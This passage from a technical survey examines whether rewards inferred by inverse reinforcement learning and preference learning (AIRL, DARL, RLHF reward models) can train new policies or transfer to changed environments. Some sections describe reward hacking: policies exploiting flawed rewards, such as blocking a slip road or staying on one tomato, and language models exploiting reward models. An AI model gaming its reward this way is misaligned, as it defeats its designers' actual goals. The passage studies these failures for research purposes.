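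Too large a change may make the task impossible for every policy. If the oracle scores no better than the random policy, the experimenter should reduce the change. If the oracle fails but the task looks solvable, a longer training run or an exact solution can show whether the optimiser caused the failure.

Environments where the task is impossible can still help explain an agent. Some of the random mazes that Villin and colleagues generated have no reachable goal. In an open maze of this kind, every cell the expert can reach is equally good, so its entropy bonus makes it move at random. If a policy retrained on the inferred reward consistently headed for one corner, that would reveal a spurious reward there. The policy's true return, without the bonus, would not reveal this error.

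A change can also be too large even when the oracle succeeds, if the retrained policy has to rely on values of R̂ that the data never constrained. Skalse and colleagues showed that demonstrations from the source do not determine the reward for new transitions. A failure in such a target may therefore reflect the data more than the inference method. To check for this, the experimenter can record the oracle's transitions in the target and count how many have close counterparts in the source data. The experimenter can also infer several rewards from the same data with different random seeds and retrain on each. If all of them pass in the source but lead to very different behaviour in the target, the data probably do not constrain the reward enough there. Levine and colleagues pointed out that their reward model could estimate its uncertainty about states unlike those it had learned from, which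 can also serve as a warning.

Villin and colleagues formalize this problem in a theorem for their own method, which bounds the shortfall in any target environment by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks with more demonstrations. The second grows with how strongly the best policy in the target depends on parts of the reward that none of the available source dynamics reveal, and more demonstrations from the same environments cannot reduce it. An engineer who has to deploy in a target where the second term is large should still run the test, and treat a failure as a reason to collect data in other environments.

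The theorem also suggests a better way to measure the size of a change in environment than how different the two environments look. For each environment, Villin's group finds the changes to the reward that would leave the expert's behaviour there the same. They then measure the angle between these sets for pairs of environments. If two mazes look nothing alike but leave the same reward errors undetected, moving from one to the other is a small change for the purposes of the test.

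### Testing on many random environments

Testing in one carefully chosen target can diagnose a particular error, but it says little about how often a reward will fail. In 2024, Yao and colleagues instead drew 100 random sets of dynamics for each of three small worlds, each set with its own random discount. In the world with the cautious, middling and risky actions, they varied the probability that each action works. In two grid worlds, they varied how often the agent moves in the direction it intends. For every target they computed one policy that was optimal for the true reward and one that was optimal for the inferred reward, and averaged the normalised value gap:

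error = (1/N) Σ (Vₙ* − V̂ₙ) / Vₙ*.

Here N is 100, Vₙ* is the oracle's true value in target n, and V̂ₙ is the true value of the policy computed from the inferred reward. An error of 0.1 means that this policy's true value is, on average, 10% below the oracle's.

The researchers tested two methods that infer a shared reward and the discounts of several experts together. In the three-action world, the method based on linear programming had an error of 0.009 (standard deviation 0.040), and the method based on maximum causal entropy had an error of 0.21 (standard deviation 0.25). The researchers traced the larger error to a wrong reward for the start state. The agent collects that reward every time an action fails, so the mistake matters more in target environments where failures are common.

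The standard deviation is more than four times the average error of 0.009, so transfer may have been poor for some targets even though it was near-perfect on average. Errors in this world can't be negative, and any set of non-negative numbers with mean m and standard deviation s must include one of at least (s² + m²)/m. If the reported spread is over the 100 targets, as it appears to be, at least one target had an error of about 0.19 or more. For the second method, the same calculation gives about 0.51, or half the achievable value. The averages don't show how many targets had errors this large, or which ones.

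The protocol can also reveal errors in rewards that fit the source perfectly. In the same world, the researchers inferred rewards from only two experts under a grid of assumed discounts. For every pair of different discounts they tried, some reward reproduced both experts' policies. About 40% of these rewards had an average error above 0.5 in the random targets.

The formula works only when oracle values are positive. In the maze experiment of Fu and colleagues, where every return was negative, it would give the failed state-action reward an error of −2.7, which is below the perfect score of zero. An oracle value close to zero is also a problem because it turns a trivial loss into a huge error. In such tasks the experimenter can report the raw gap, or use the score that compares the retrained policy with the moved imitator and the oracle.

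An average shows how the reward would do in a typical draw from the chosen set of environments. Someone who will deploy a robot in one unknown building also needs the worst case, which Villin and colleagues report. The worst case can only stay the same or get worse as the experimenter adds targets, so a worst case over 1,000 targets is a harsher standard than one over 100. With deep reinforcement learning, the worst result may also come from a failed training run. Exact solutions avoid this problem in small environments. In larger ones, the experimenter should retrain both the oracle and the R̂-trained policy in the worst target, with new random seeds, before attributing the result to the reward.

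If the failure persists, the next step is to find its cause. Yao et al. changed the dynamics and the discount together, so a large error could come from either. Restoring the source discount in the worst target environment, and then the source dynamics, shows which change caused the failure.

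## Evidence that a good fit does not ensure a reusable reward

In several experiments, policies retrained on an inferred reward failed even in the source environment, although the imitation policy trained alongside that reward did well there. Evaluating only the imitation policy would have made these rewards look successful.

### Retraining in the unchanged maze

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues retrained policies in the maze with the movable wall. They gave AIRL 100,000 time steps of expert demonstrations and inferred two rewards, one based on the state alone and one based on the state and the action. Because AIRL's results varied a lot between runs, they ran it five times for each reward and kept the run with the highest true return. They trained new policies on the frozen reward, using nine random seeds in the source maze and nine in a maze with the wall moved. They trained each policy for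 a million time steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

The table gives the mean true returns, with four other rewards for comparison. The regression reward is a network fitted directly to the values of the true reward, and the preference reward comes from comparisons of short fragments of behaviour. The researchers wrote the "mirage" reward by hand and made it deliberately faulty.

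| Reward | Imitation policy, source | Retrained policy, source | Retrained policy, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (oracle) | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Both imitation policies did about as well as the oracle, which averaged −5.19 (95% confidence interval −6.04 to −4.46). New policies trained on the same rewards in the same maze scored about 22 and 26 points lower than the imitation policies. Moving the wall did not lower scores further, and both AIRL rewards produced slightly better policies in the target maze than in the source maze.

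Bad luck in retraining cannot explain these scores. For the state-only reward, both ends of the confidence interval round to −27.3, so the nine policies must have had almost the same return. The maze was also not too hard for PPO, since policies trained on the regression and preference rewards nearly matched the oracle. Those two methods had more informative labels than AIRL. Their data also came from fixed policies rather than an imitation policy that was still learning, so their success does not show which of these advantages AIRL needed.

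The experiment shows that an AIRL reward can be useless for training a new policy even when its own imitation policy is excellent. It does not show how often this happens, because the nine policies in each cell all trained on one inferred reward. Gleave and colleagues point out that keeping the best of five runs should have biased the results in AIRL's favor. The bias may have been smaller than they thought, because a run that produces a good imitation policy does not necessarily produce a good reward.

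A small error can be enough to make a reward fail in retraining. The mirage reward equals the true reward everywhere except around one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The expert has no reason to go near that spot, so its demonstrations contain almost no evidence of the error. A policy trained on the mirage reward eventually finds the spot, and the retrained policies did about as badly as those trained on the state-action AIRL reward. This doesn't prove that the AIRL rewards had a similar spot where the reward was too high. Gleave's group suggest only that those rewards were reasonable on the transitions the imitation policy made and wrong on the different transitions that a new policy makes.

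### Why the 2018 maze result came out differently

Two years earlier, Fu and colleagues retrained policies on state-only AIRL rewards in the same kind of maze, and those policies came within 0.37 points of the oracle after the wall moved, so it must have been possible to train a policy from scratch on their rewards. The two studies reached opposite results with the same algorithm and task.

One difference between them is the form of the reward. Fu's group used a linear function for the reward term, while Gleave's group used a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. A linear function rises steadily in one direction, so it cannot have an isolated peak in a corner without data. That restriction may prevent the most damaging errors in a maze with a single goal, but it would also prevent the learner from representing a more complicated true reward.

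The studies also differ in how they trained the policies. Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation throughout. Gleave and colleagues used PPO, with an entropy weight of 1.0 while inferring the reward and 0.01 while retraining. The lower weight makes a new policy follow the reward more closely, including its errors. They took their AIRL settings from an existing open-source implementation and changed only the length of training, because they wanted a range of rewards for testing distance measures rather than the best performance from AIRL.

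Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so nobody can tell from the published results which of them matters. A good transfer score for AIRL in one set-up does not apply to a reward inferred with AIRL in another, so engineers need to test each new reward.

### Better imitation, worse reward

Preference learning can produce the same gap. It usually repeats a cycle in which the imitation policy trains on the current reward, the learner cuts the policy's behaviour into fragments, a labeller compares pairs of fragments, and the learner refits the reward to all the comparisons collected so far. In 2023, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the imitation policy trained between sets of comparisons.

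The main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run. Total practice during reward learning ranged from 1 million to 8 million time steps, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. A program labelled the fragments according to the true reward, with random errors as in the standard preference model.

As practice increased, the imitation policies improved, but new policies trained on the inferred rewards got worse. An engineer who chose the settings by how well the imitation policy performed would have picked the longest practice, which produced the least reusable reward. This evidence is stronger than a single failed reward would be, because it comes from ten separately inferred rewards for each setting, with five new policies trained on each. The true reward in HalfCheetah is also close to a linear function of the reward network's inputs, so the network should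 have been able to represent it easily.

McKinney and colleagues examined the comparisons to find the cause. In an example with 8 million steps of practice, nearly all the fragments had a high true reward, because the imitation policy had become good before most of the comparisons were made. With 1 million steps, the fragments covered the whole range from bad to good. The researchers suggest that in the first case the reward network learns fine distinctions between good runs but very little about how to get from stumbling to running. A new policy needs that information because it starts with random movements.

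They present this as a hypothesis. A direct test would add comparisons of poor behaviour to the 8-million-step data and check whether performance after retraining recovers. More practice did not significantly increase the failures in their small grid worlds, so the effect is not universal. However, they note that policies have also failed to relearn from frozen rewards in more complex tasks, citing a short Atari test that Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018.

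Someone who only wants a policy for the source environment doesn't need a reusable reward, because they can keep the imitation policy and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues argue that this is policy learning, with the reward as a training aid, and that calling it reward learning is misleading.

### False peaks in a world of two rooms

In a second experiment by McKinney and colleagues, two rooms are joined by a small doorway, and the true reward function rewards the agent for staying in the inside room. The world is small enough for the researchers to compute the retrained policy directly from the reward, apart from a small entropy bonus, so a failure must come from the reward itself rather than from poor policy training.

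A repeat of the experiment used 20 random seeds. When a single network supplied the reward, some retrained policies did much better than their imitation policies, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every retrained policy did at least as well as its imitation policy. The imitation policies performed about the same in both cases, so one could not tell from their returns that the averaged reward was much safer.

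The imitation policies spend most of their time in the inside room, so the comparisons provide little information about the outside one. The reward network still assigns a reward to every state there, and in some runs that reward is higher than any the agent can get inside. In those runs, the retrained policy leaves the inside room, where it was supposed to stay.

A simple calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose that 100 states without data all have a true reward of 0, and that a network's errors in those states are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the 100 errors will be about 2.5 on average. If the best state with data has a reward of 2, a policy that maximises the inferred reward will usually choose the state with the largest error instead. Averaging five networks with independent errors divides the standard deviation by √5, which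 reduces the largest error to about 1.1 on average, so the policy will choose the state with data.

The errors average zero, and about half of them make a state look worse than it is, but optimisation turns them into a systematic problem because it steers the policy towards states that the errors make look better. Averaging the networks' outputs helps only to the extent that the networks make different mistakes. McKinney and colleagues encouraged such differences by training each network on a different random resample of the comparisons, but resampling cannot supply information about a room that none of the comparisons show.

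### Adversarial rewards that fail at the source

In 2024, Sapora and colleagues tested for the same problem in four simulated walking robots (Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid). They gave the learner 100 demonstrations from an expert trained with PPO, inferred a reward by adversarial training, and used that reward to retrain policies in the source environment with five random seeds. In Ant, the retrained policy's true return was negative. In the other three, the policies improved at first but levelled off well below the expert's performance.

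The inferred rewards in these experiments depended only on the state, so restricting a reward's inputs to the state does not guarantee that a new policy can learn from the reward.

The failure Sapora and colleagues found was at least partly due to how they trained the classifier. They built their system on GAIL, and theory predicts that a fully trained GAIL classifier gives the same signal everywhere, which explains why the basic version might fail. But when they changed how they trained the classifier and kept the same overall design, new policies learned much better from the resulting rewards. Not all adversarial methods fail this check, either. McKinney and colleagues report that policies retrained on rewards from *f-IRL* matched the expert.

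### How the reward and the imitation policy come apart

Older IRL algorithms trained a policy to completion on each candidate reward before adjusting the reward. This was slow, but each round was in effect a retraining test that would reveal whether the reward could produce good behaviour from scratch. Modern adversarial methods save time by training the policy only a little in each round, so the reward only has to improve the current imitation policy by a small step. As Sapora and colleagues explain, these methods therefore lose the assurance that the final reward can train a new policy.

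Suppose a robot is learning to run. Its first imitation policy falls over immediately, so the classifier learns to give a high reward for staying upright. Once the policy stops falling, the classifier concentrates on details of the stride that still distinguish it from the expert. A neural network uses the same weights to compute the reward for every posture, so adjusting them for strides can also change the low values for fallen postures, which would stay fixed in a table with one entry per posture. This doesn't affect the imitation policy, because it no longer falls. But a new policy begins by falling over, and the reward may no longer penalize it for that.

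Preference learning keeps every comparison, so it does not discard old data in this way. Its weakness in HalfCheetah was having too few comparisons of poor behaviour to begin with. In both cases, the reward ends up accurate in the states a skilled policy visits but unreliable in other states, where an unskilled policy spends its early training.

Sapora and colleagues found related evidence when they tried to speed up retraining with potential shaping. In theory, the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, which gives the return that policy would earn from each state. They added an estimate of it, taken from the expert's training, to the inferred reward. This helped in Ant but slowed learning in Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. They attribute the slowdown to the estimate being accurate only in the states the expert visits, while a new policy starts out in very different ones.

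### Three changes that made retraining work

Sapora and colleagues improve the training procedure with three main changes. The first is a policy buffer, which works like the 20-round memory of Fu and colleagues but stores the behaviour of every imitation policy since the start. The classifier always trains on this whole history, so its training data still includes the early falls long after the current policy has stopped falling.

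The second change replaces the single classifier with the average of five classifiers, each paired with its own imitation policy. The policies visit different states, so together the classifiers are trained on more of the environment than one classifier would be. The average should also have smaller false peaks, as in the two-room world.

Finally, the procedure sometimes resets an imitation policy to random weights in the middle of training. The classifier then has to give a useful signal for the mistakes of an untrained policy. Resets are frequent at first and become steadily rarer, so the imitation policy still has time to match the expert. They restore some of the retraining that older algorithms did in every round, but require much less computation.

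With these changes and stronger regularisation of the classifier, policies retrained in the source environment did significantly better, although in Walker and Ant this took a lot of training. The main comparison introduces all the changes at once, so it does not show how much each contributes. An engineer can sensibly adopt the whole set, but a buffer or an ensemble alone may not be enough.

### From the source to altered robots

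Sapora and colleagues then ran two transfer tests. In the "trembling hand" test, the environment replaced the policy's chosen action with a random one 5% of the time, so the robot ended up in postures that the expert never had to recover from. In the harder test, the researchers randomized the robot's limb lengths and joint ranges, with many values well outside what the expert had experienced, and tested ten variants of each robot.

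In both tests, behavioural cloning came last, policies retrained on the improved reward did better, and policies retrained on that reward with an added potential did best. Behavioural cloning lost much more performance with altered limbs than with a trembling hand, which makes sense because the right action for one body can be wrong for another.

These results support the case for inferring a reward at all, since a new policy trained on it worked on bodies for which the recorded actions no longer did. They are less informative about the reward's accuracy, because ranking the methods does not measure how far the best one falls short of an oracle.

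Adding a potential to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The higher final scores with the potential therefore mean that training on the plain reward had stalled or run out of time, not that the shaped reward is more accurate.

### Fitting every comparison and still missing the point

A more recent study, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), tests whether a reward can pass retraining when the method itself includes retraining. It starts with a seriously flawed reward written by a person. In the traffic task, for example, the written reward increases with the average speed of all vehicles. A policy trained on it uses self-driving cars to block the slip road so that traffic already on the motorway can go faster.

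One of their baselines, which infers a reward from preferences alone, gives a simple example of a reward that fits the data well but produces a bad policy. An agent moves around a grid and has to water all the tomatoes. The true reward is given only for the first visit to each tomato. In many of the 1,800 comparisons used for training, the preferred run visited more tomatoes. The baseline inferred a reward for entering any square with a tomato, which agrees with those comparisons. The policy trained on that reward went to one tomato and stayed there.

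None of the compared runs exploited this error, because no policy had yet been rewarded for doing so. Further comparisons could correct it and introduce another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that this baseline's true return rose and fell as the data grew, because small changes in the reward led to large changes in the policy.

Their own method keeps the written reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, it trains a policy on the corrected reward and compares that policy's runs with runs from a reference policy, an existing controller that may be quite poor. It then fits a new correction to all the comparisons so far. Two penalties keep the correction small. One applies to pairs of runs that the written reward already ranks correctly. The other applies to the preferred run in pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly, so the method tends to lower the reward of the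 worse run rather than raise that of the better one.

This preference for lowering rewards matters because optimisation does not expose every error. If a reward is too high somewhere, a policy will go there, and the next round of comparisons will reveal the mistake. But if raising the reward for the reference policy's behaviour makes that behaviour look better than it is, the next policy may copy it and never try anything better. Hatgis-Kessell's group saw this happen in the tomato grid when they removed the penalties.

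The researchers tested the final rewards by training new policies on them with new random seeds, and these policies reliably did well. They also trained policies for longer than the repair procedure had. In traffic control and in a simulation of pandemic lockdowns, longer training gave the same or better true returns. In the third task, giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, the true return eventually fell. A reward can therefore pass a test with new seeds at the original training length but fail when policies are trained on it for longer.

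The successes fit the explanation for the earlier failures. Each round of repair trains a policy on the latest reward and collects comparisons of its behaviour, which expose errors in how the reward scores that behaviour and allow them to be corrected. Longer training leads the policy to behaviour that the comparisons did not cover. The insulin task may also have been unusual because its written reward penalised the treatment that was best for the patient as well as overvaluing cheap treatment. The study does not establish which of these caused the decline.

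During repair, the policies in all three of these tasks start from the reference policy's weights. If the retrained policies also started from those weights, retraining was a weaker test than it would have been from random weights. The tests also took place in the source environments, so they are evidence that the rewards are reusable but not that they transfer.

### Reward models for language models

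Developers of language models use preference learning on a large scale. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually measure the reward model's fit by how accurately it predicts people's choices between new pairs.

According to McKinney and colleagues' summary, Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that a reward model predicted human choices less accurately when it gave the two answers higher scores. Accuracy matters most at high scores because training pushes the language model towards answers that receive them.

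An average over all pairs can hide the problem. Suppose a reward model predicts 80% of choices correctly on ordinary answers but does no better than chance on very high-scoring ones. If 5% of the test pairs are high-scoring, its overall accuracy is still 78.5%. A language model trained on it for long enough will produce mostly high-scoring answers, which the reward model can't rank better than chance. McKinney's group also cite work in which language models learned to exploit their reward models when training went on for too long.

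Developers limit the damage by keeping the new policy close to one they already trust. They maximise

(return under R̂) − λ × D(π, π_ref),

where D measures how far the new policy π departs from the reference policy π_ref, and λ sets how much that counts. The penalty keeps the language model among answers similar to those on which the reward model learned. A good result under this penalty shows that the reward model is useful near the reference policy. It does not show that the reward model would survive free optimisation, as a retraining test of the kind used in mazes would require.

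How well the penalty works depends on the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that with a poor reference policy, a large λ holds the new policy back and a small λ lets it exploit the reward. They tested the penalty in their four control tasks, with the flawed written rewards and weak reference policies. Repairing the reward gave better policies, even though they used the true reward to select the best form of the penalty. Language models usually have much stronger reference policies than these tasks did, but the penalty should depend on the reference policy in a similar way.

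For the same reason, a reward model may be unreliable for training a different language model. The new model writes different answers from the start, and a penalty that keeps it near its own reference policy may keep it far from the answers that people compared. The original accuracy figure does not cover these new answers. Before reusing the reward model, a developer would need to collect human comparisons of the new model's answers, including some from late in its training, and measure accuracy on those.

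## Inferring state-only rewards with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is designed to keep the source dynamics out of the inferred reward by making that reward depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues introduced it in 2018, together with two theorems about rewards that remain valid when the dynamics change. One theorem is missing a necessary assumption, and the other is false as stated. AIRL still works in some environments, and corrected versions of the theorems help explain which ones.

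### How the training alternates

In each round, AIRL runs the current imitation policy π and records its transitions. It then trains a discriminator, a classifier that estimates how likely it is that a transition came from the expert and not from the policy. The discriminator has the form

D(s, a, s') = exp f(s, a, s') / (exp f(s, a, s') + π(a | s)),

where f is a learned function. The algorithm already knows π(a | s), the probability of the action under the current policy, so training the discriminator changes only f.

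The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). The average of −log π over the policy's actions is the policy's entropy, so training maximises f plus the entropy bonus from the maximum-entropy model.

Suppose that in some state the expert goes left 90% of the time and the current policy goes left half the time. If both visit the state equally often, the best discriminator gives 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64 for left and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17 for right. f is then log 0.9 for left and log 0.1 for right. The policy's reward is log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 for left and log(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61 for right, so the policy learns to go left more often. Once it goes left 90% of the time, both rewards are zero and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

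GAN-GCL, the older method in the maze and ant comparison, applies the same formula to whole runs, which makes training very noisy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, points out that the version for single transitions doesn't follow exactly from the version for whole runs. An exact classifier of single transitions would have to account for every history that could lead to each transition. The single-transition version is justified because it gives the right update for the reward when the policy is already optimal for the current f.

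### Why an unrestricted f copies the expert

If f can be any function of state and action, and training succeeds completely, f(s, a) equals log π_E(a | s), where π_E is the expert's policy. In the maximum-entropy model this is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how good an action is relative to the value V(s) of the state. The advantage shows which action the expert prefers, but it can't be used to tell whether the action was rewarding in itself or led somewhere useful under the source dynamics.

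A short calculation shows what happens when a new policy trains on this f with the same entropy bonus. Suppose every state has a value of zero. Each action is then worth log π_E(a | s), and the value of the state is

log Σ exp(log π_E(a | s)) = log Σ π_E(a | s) = log 1 = 0,

which agrees with the starting assumption. The best policy picks each action with probability π_E(a | s). The dynamics appear nowhere in the calculation, so the retrained policy repeats the expert's old action probabilities in every environment.

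Retraining on an unrestricted f therefore has about the same result as transferring the imitator to the changed environment, but takes more computation. This is consistent with the 2018 maze result, where the policy retrained on the state-action AIRL reward scored about the same as the transferred imitator. Without the entropy bonus, the new policy may behave differently, but only by spending more time in states where the expert was predictable.

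Fu and colleagues also showed the problem in small random worlds with 16 states and four actions, where only one state gave a reward. After they changed the dynamics, a policy computed from the state-action reward did only slightly better than a random one. A state-only reward matched the true reward up to a constant, and the policy computed from it was optimal.

### Separating the reward from the value function

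To get a state-only reward, AIRL restricts f to the form

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The reason for this form is easiest to see when the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. The expert's advantage is then

A(s, a) = R(s) + γV(s') − V(s),

which has the same structure. Setting g = R and h = V fits the demonstrations perfectly. Everything that depends on the source dynamics is then in h, which the experimenter discards.

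However, other choices of g and h may fit equally well, depending on which transitions between states are possible. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. If X is linked to Y and Y to Z, then X is also linked to Z. An environment meets their decomposability condition if all its states are linked to one another.

Their sufficiency theorem applies when the true reward depends only on the state and the source environment meets this condition. Any state-only reward that produces the expert's policy in the source is then disentangled under all dynamics. Their necessity theorem is the converse, that a reward disentangled under all dynamics must be state-only.

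To prove sufficiency, write the inferred reward as R(s) + e(s), where e is the error. Both rewards produce the same maximum-entropy policy in the source, so the error must have the form of a shaping term averaged over next states:

e(s) = γE[Φ(s') | s, a] − Φ(s), for every action a.

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. If the dynamics are deterministic, each action leads to a single next state, so all the states reachable from s in one step must have the same potential. Linked states therefore have the same potential, and if all states are linked, Φ equals some constant c everywhere. The error is then (γ − 1)c in every state, which doesn't change which policies are optimal as long as episodes have a fixed length.

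The same argument, applied to the difference between h and V, shows that AIRL recovers h = V + c and g = R + (1 − γ)c in Kang's version of the result. This assumes that training reaches its exact optimum, and Gleave and Toyer point out that AIRL doesn't guarantee this. The AIRL rewards that failed retraining in an unchanged maze therefore don't contradict the theorem.

### A chessboard with no way to stand still

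The decomposability condition fails, for example, on a chessboard where the agent must move one square up, down, left or right at every step. Each move takes the agent to a square of the opposite color, so squares of the same color are linked to each other, but no white square is linked to a black one.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for each step that the agent begins on a particular black square, the goal, and 0 elsewhere, and the inferred reward adds a bonus of 3 on every white square. In the source environment, the agent collects this bonus on every second step, whatever it does. With γ = 0.9, the bonus adds 15.8 to the return of every policy if the agent starts on white and 14.2 if it starts on black. The bonus therefore never affects the agent's choices, and demonstrations in the source environment cannot reveal it, however many there are.

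The target environment now allows the agent to stay where it is, and the agent starts on a white square next to the goal. The table compares three plans, without an entropy bonus.

| Plan in the target | True return | Return under the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the goal and stay there | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| Go back and forth between the start and the goal | 4.7 | 20.5 |
| Stay on the white starting square | 0 | 30.0 |

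The oracle goes to the goal, but a policy retrained on the inferred reward never moves and has a regret of 9, even though that reward is state-only and fits the source environment perfectly. A bonus below 1 would have been harmless from this starting square, but the demonstrations don't limit its size.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) generalize the construction in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. If every move from one set of states leads to a second set, and the agent can enter the second set only from the first, a reward added in the first can cancel one subtracted in the second. The three-state world in Fu and colleagues' appendix has this structure because the agent alternates between S and either A or B.

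Allowing the expert to stay put in the source would solve the problem, because a white square could then lead to itself as well as to its black neighbours, which links the two colours. A reward model that is linear in the agent's coordinates, like the reward term Fu and colleagues used in their maze, would also prevent the error. Unlike a table with one entry per square, it can't contain a bonus for white squares, because its values can't alternate between neighbouring squares.

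### When actions have random outcomes

The proof of the sufficiency theorem requires deterministic dynamics, although Fu and colleagues don't include this condition in the theorem. If an action can lead to several states, the equation for e(s) restricts only the average potential of those states.

Suppose there are three rooms, X, Y and Z. From any room, one action always leads to Y, and another leads to X or Z with equal probability. The true reward is 1 in Z and 0 elsewhere, and the inferred reward is 1 in X and 0 elsewhere. Under both rewards, the first action earns 0 and the second earns 0.5 on average, so the expert's behaviour fits both equally well. All three rooms are linked and both rewards are state-only, but if the target environment lets the agent choose between X and Z, a policy retrained on the inferred reward always chooses X, where the true reward is 0.

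Cao and colleagues make the same point with a world that has only one action. Its states can all be linked, but the agent has no choices, so its behavior gives no information about its reward. According to Kang, random dynamics require a stronger condition, under which only a constant potential has the same average after every action.

This condition probably held in the random worlds where Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward. Four actions in each of 16 states give 48 equations for 16 potentials, and randomly drawn dynamics almost always leave constant potentials as the only solution. Kang also notes that random outcomes make f harder to fit, because h(s') varies with the outcome but the advantage doesn't.

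Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose replacing decomposability with the condition that P − I has rank n − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the optimal policy, I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states. The chessboard example shows that this condition is not enough. It holds whenever the policy can get from any state to any other, as a maximum-entropy expert on a chessboard can, but the expert's behaviour still doesn't reveal the bonus for white squares. The derivation averages the equations for e(s) over the policy's actions, and so loses the requirement that every action give the same result.

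### Does a transferable reward have to be state-only?

The potential-shaped reward on (s, a, s') in the three-state world is a counterexample to the necessity theorem. Fu and colleagues miss it because their proof considers only one reward in that world, a reward on (s, a). Their example proves that some action-dependent rewards fail, but the theorem claims that every reward that isn't state-only fails under some dynamics.

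The claim is correct for rewards on (s, a) when the true reward is state-only. For any state, there are possible dynamics under which all its actions lead to the same next state. The true reward makes those actions equally good, so a disentangled reward must do so too, which requires giving them all the same value. Since this holds for every state, the disentangled reward can't depend on the action.

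For rewards on (s, a, s'), the same construction shows that the error F, the inferred reward minus the true one, can't depend on the action once s and s' are fixed. It can still depend on s'. To see how, suppose that s has one action that stays in s and another that leads to a state y, where the agent remains for good. If the two rewards produce the same maximum-entropy policy, the error must change the value of both actions by the same amount. Staying changes it by F(s, s)/(1 − γ), and moving changes it by F(s, y) + γF(y, y)/(1 − γ). Setting these equal and writing Φ(s) = −F(s, s)/(1 − γ) gives

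F(s, y) = γΦ(y) − Φ(s).

The correct theorem for maximum-entropy policies is that a reward is disentangled under all dynamics if and only if it differs from the true reward only by potential shaping. If the true reward is state-only, a state-only inferred reward is one of many safe choices.

In theory, AIRL's full f with a state-only g would transfer as well as g alone, because f takes the actual next state as an input, provided h is defined consistently in every state. The important restriction is to keep actions out of g, because including them could make g depend on the old dynamics again.

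The error in the necessity theorem seems to have attracted little notice. Zhang's group and Kang both examine the theory closely, but they ask when AIRL can recover a state-only reward, not whether a transferable reward has to be one. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) makes a different mistake and describes g as disentangled even when it depends on the action. Kang shows why that is wrong. In a deterministic environment with next state T(s, a), any function h at all fits the expert if g is

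g(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) − γh(T(s, a)) + h(s),

and this g contains the source dynamics T.

### What a state-only reward can't express

In some tasks, the true reward depends on the action. Suppose two gears take a car to the same place at the same speed, but one burns more fuel, and the expert usually avoids it. A state-only AIRL model gives both gears the same f, because both take the car from the same state to the same next state. A policy trained on f uses each gear half the time. Adding the fuel level to the state would fix this, since the gears would then lead to different states.

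Rewards for movement are less of a problem than they seem. If x is the agent's position, a reward for the distance covered in one step is

x(s') − x(s) = [γx(s') − x(s)] + (1 − γ)x(s').

The part in square brackets is potential shaping, so rewarding an agent for running forwards is equivalent to giving it a small reward for being far forward. A state-only model can represent this second reward if the state includes position.

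Fu and colleagues measured how much the restriction reduced imitation performance in the source environment. The percentages below give each imitation policy's return on a scale where the random policy's return is 0% and the expert's is 100%.

| Task | Random | Expert | AIRL, states and actions | AIRL, states only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −654.5 | −179.6 | −204.7 (95%) | −221.5 (91%) |
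| Ant | −108.1 | 1,537.9 | 1,238.6 (82%) | 1,089.3 (73%) |
| Swimmer | −11.5 | 141.1 | 139.1 (99%) | 136.4 (97%) |
| HalfCheetah | −988.4 | 1,811.2 | 1,839.8 (101%) | 891.9 (67%) |

The state-only version does worse in all four tasks, but the gap is large only in HalfCheetah. Fu and colleagues don't explain this gap. One possible cause is that HalfCheetah's true reward includes a penalty for effort, which depends on the action, but the restricted discriminator may also have been harder to train. These are the returns of imitation policies, so they don't show how well either reward would train a new policy.

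### An ensemble that allows rewards on actions

*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) presents DARL, a method meant to infer a reward that depends on actions without absorbing the source dynamics. One network encodes the state, another encodes the action, and the discriminator receives only the two codes. A further network predicts the next state from the codes. Training penalises the encoders when this prediction is accurate, so that the codes carry as little information about the next state as possible. If the discriminator can't infer the next state from the codes, it can't build the source dynamics into the reward.

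In a simulated robot, the next state is very similar to the current one, so a code that reveals nothing about the next state can't reveal much about the current state either. The strength of the penalty therefore has to be a compromise. In HalfCheetah, a reward inferred without the penalty could train a policy in the source environment but not under changed dynamics. Too strong a penalty removed information that the reward needed.

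DARL also addresses forgetting in the discriminator. Luo and colleagues trained GAIL on HalfCheetah, saved its discriminator at regular intervals, and applied each copy to behaviour ranging from poor to good. The early discriminators distinguished poor behaviour from the expert's, but the final ones didn't, and even gave it a higher reward than good behaviour. DARL therefore saves a discriminator every five iterations and averages all of them, about 100 over a full run.

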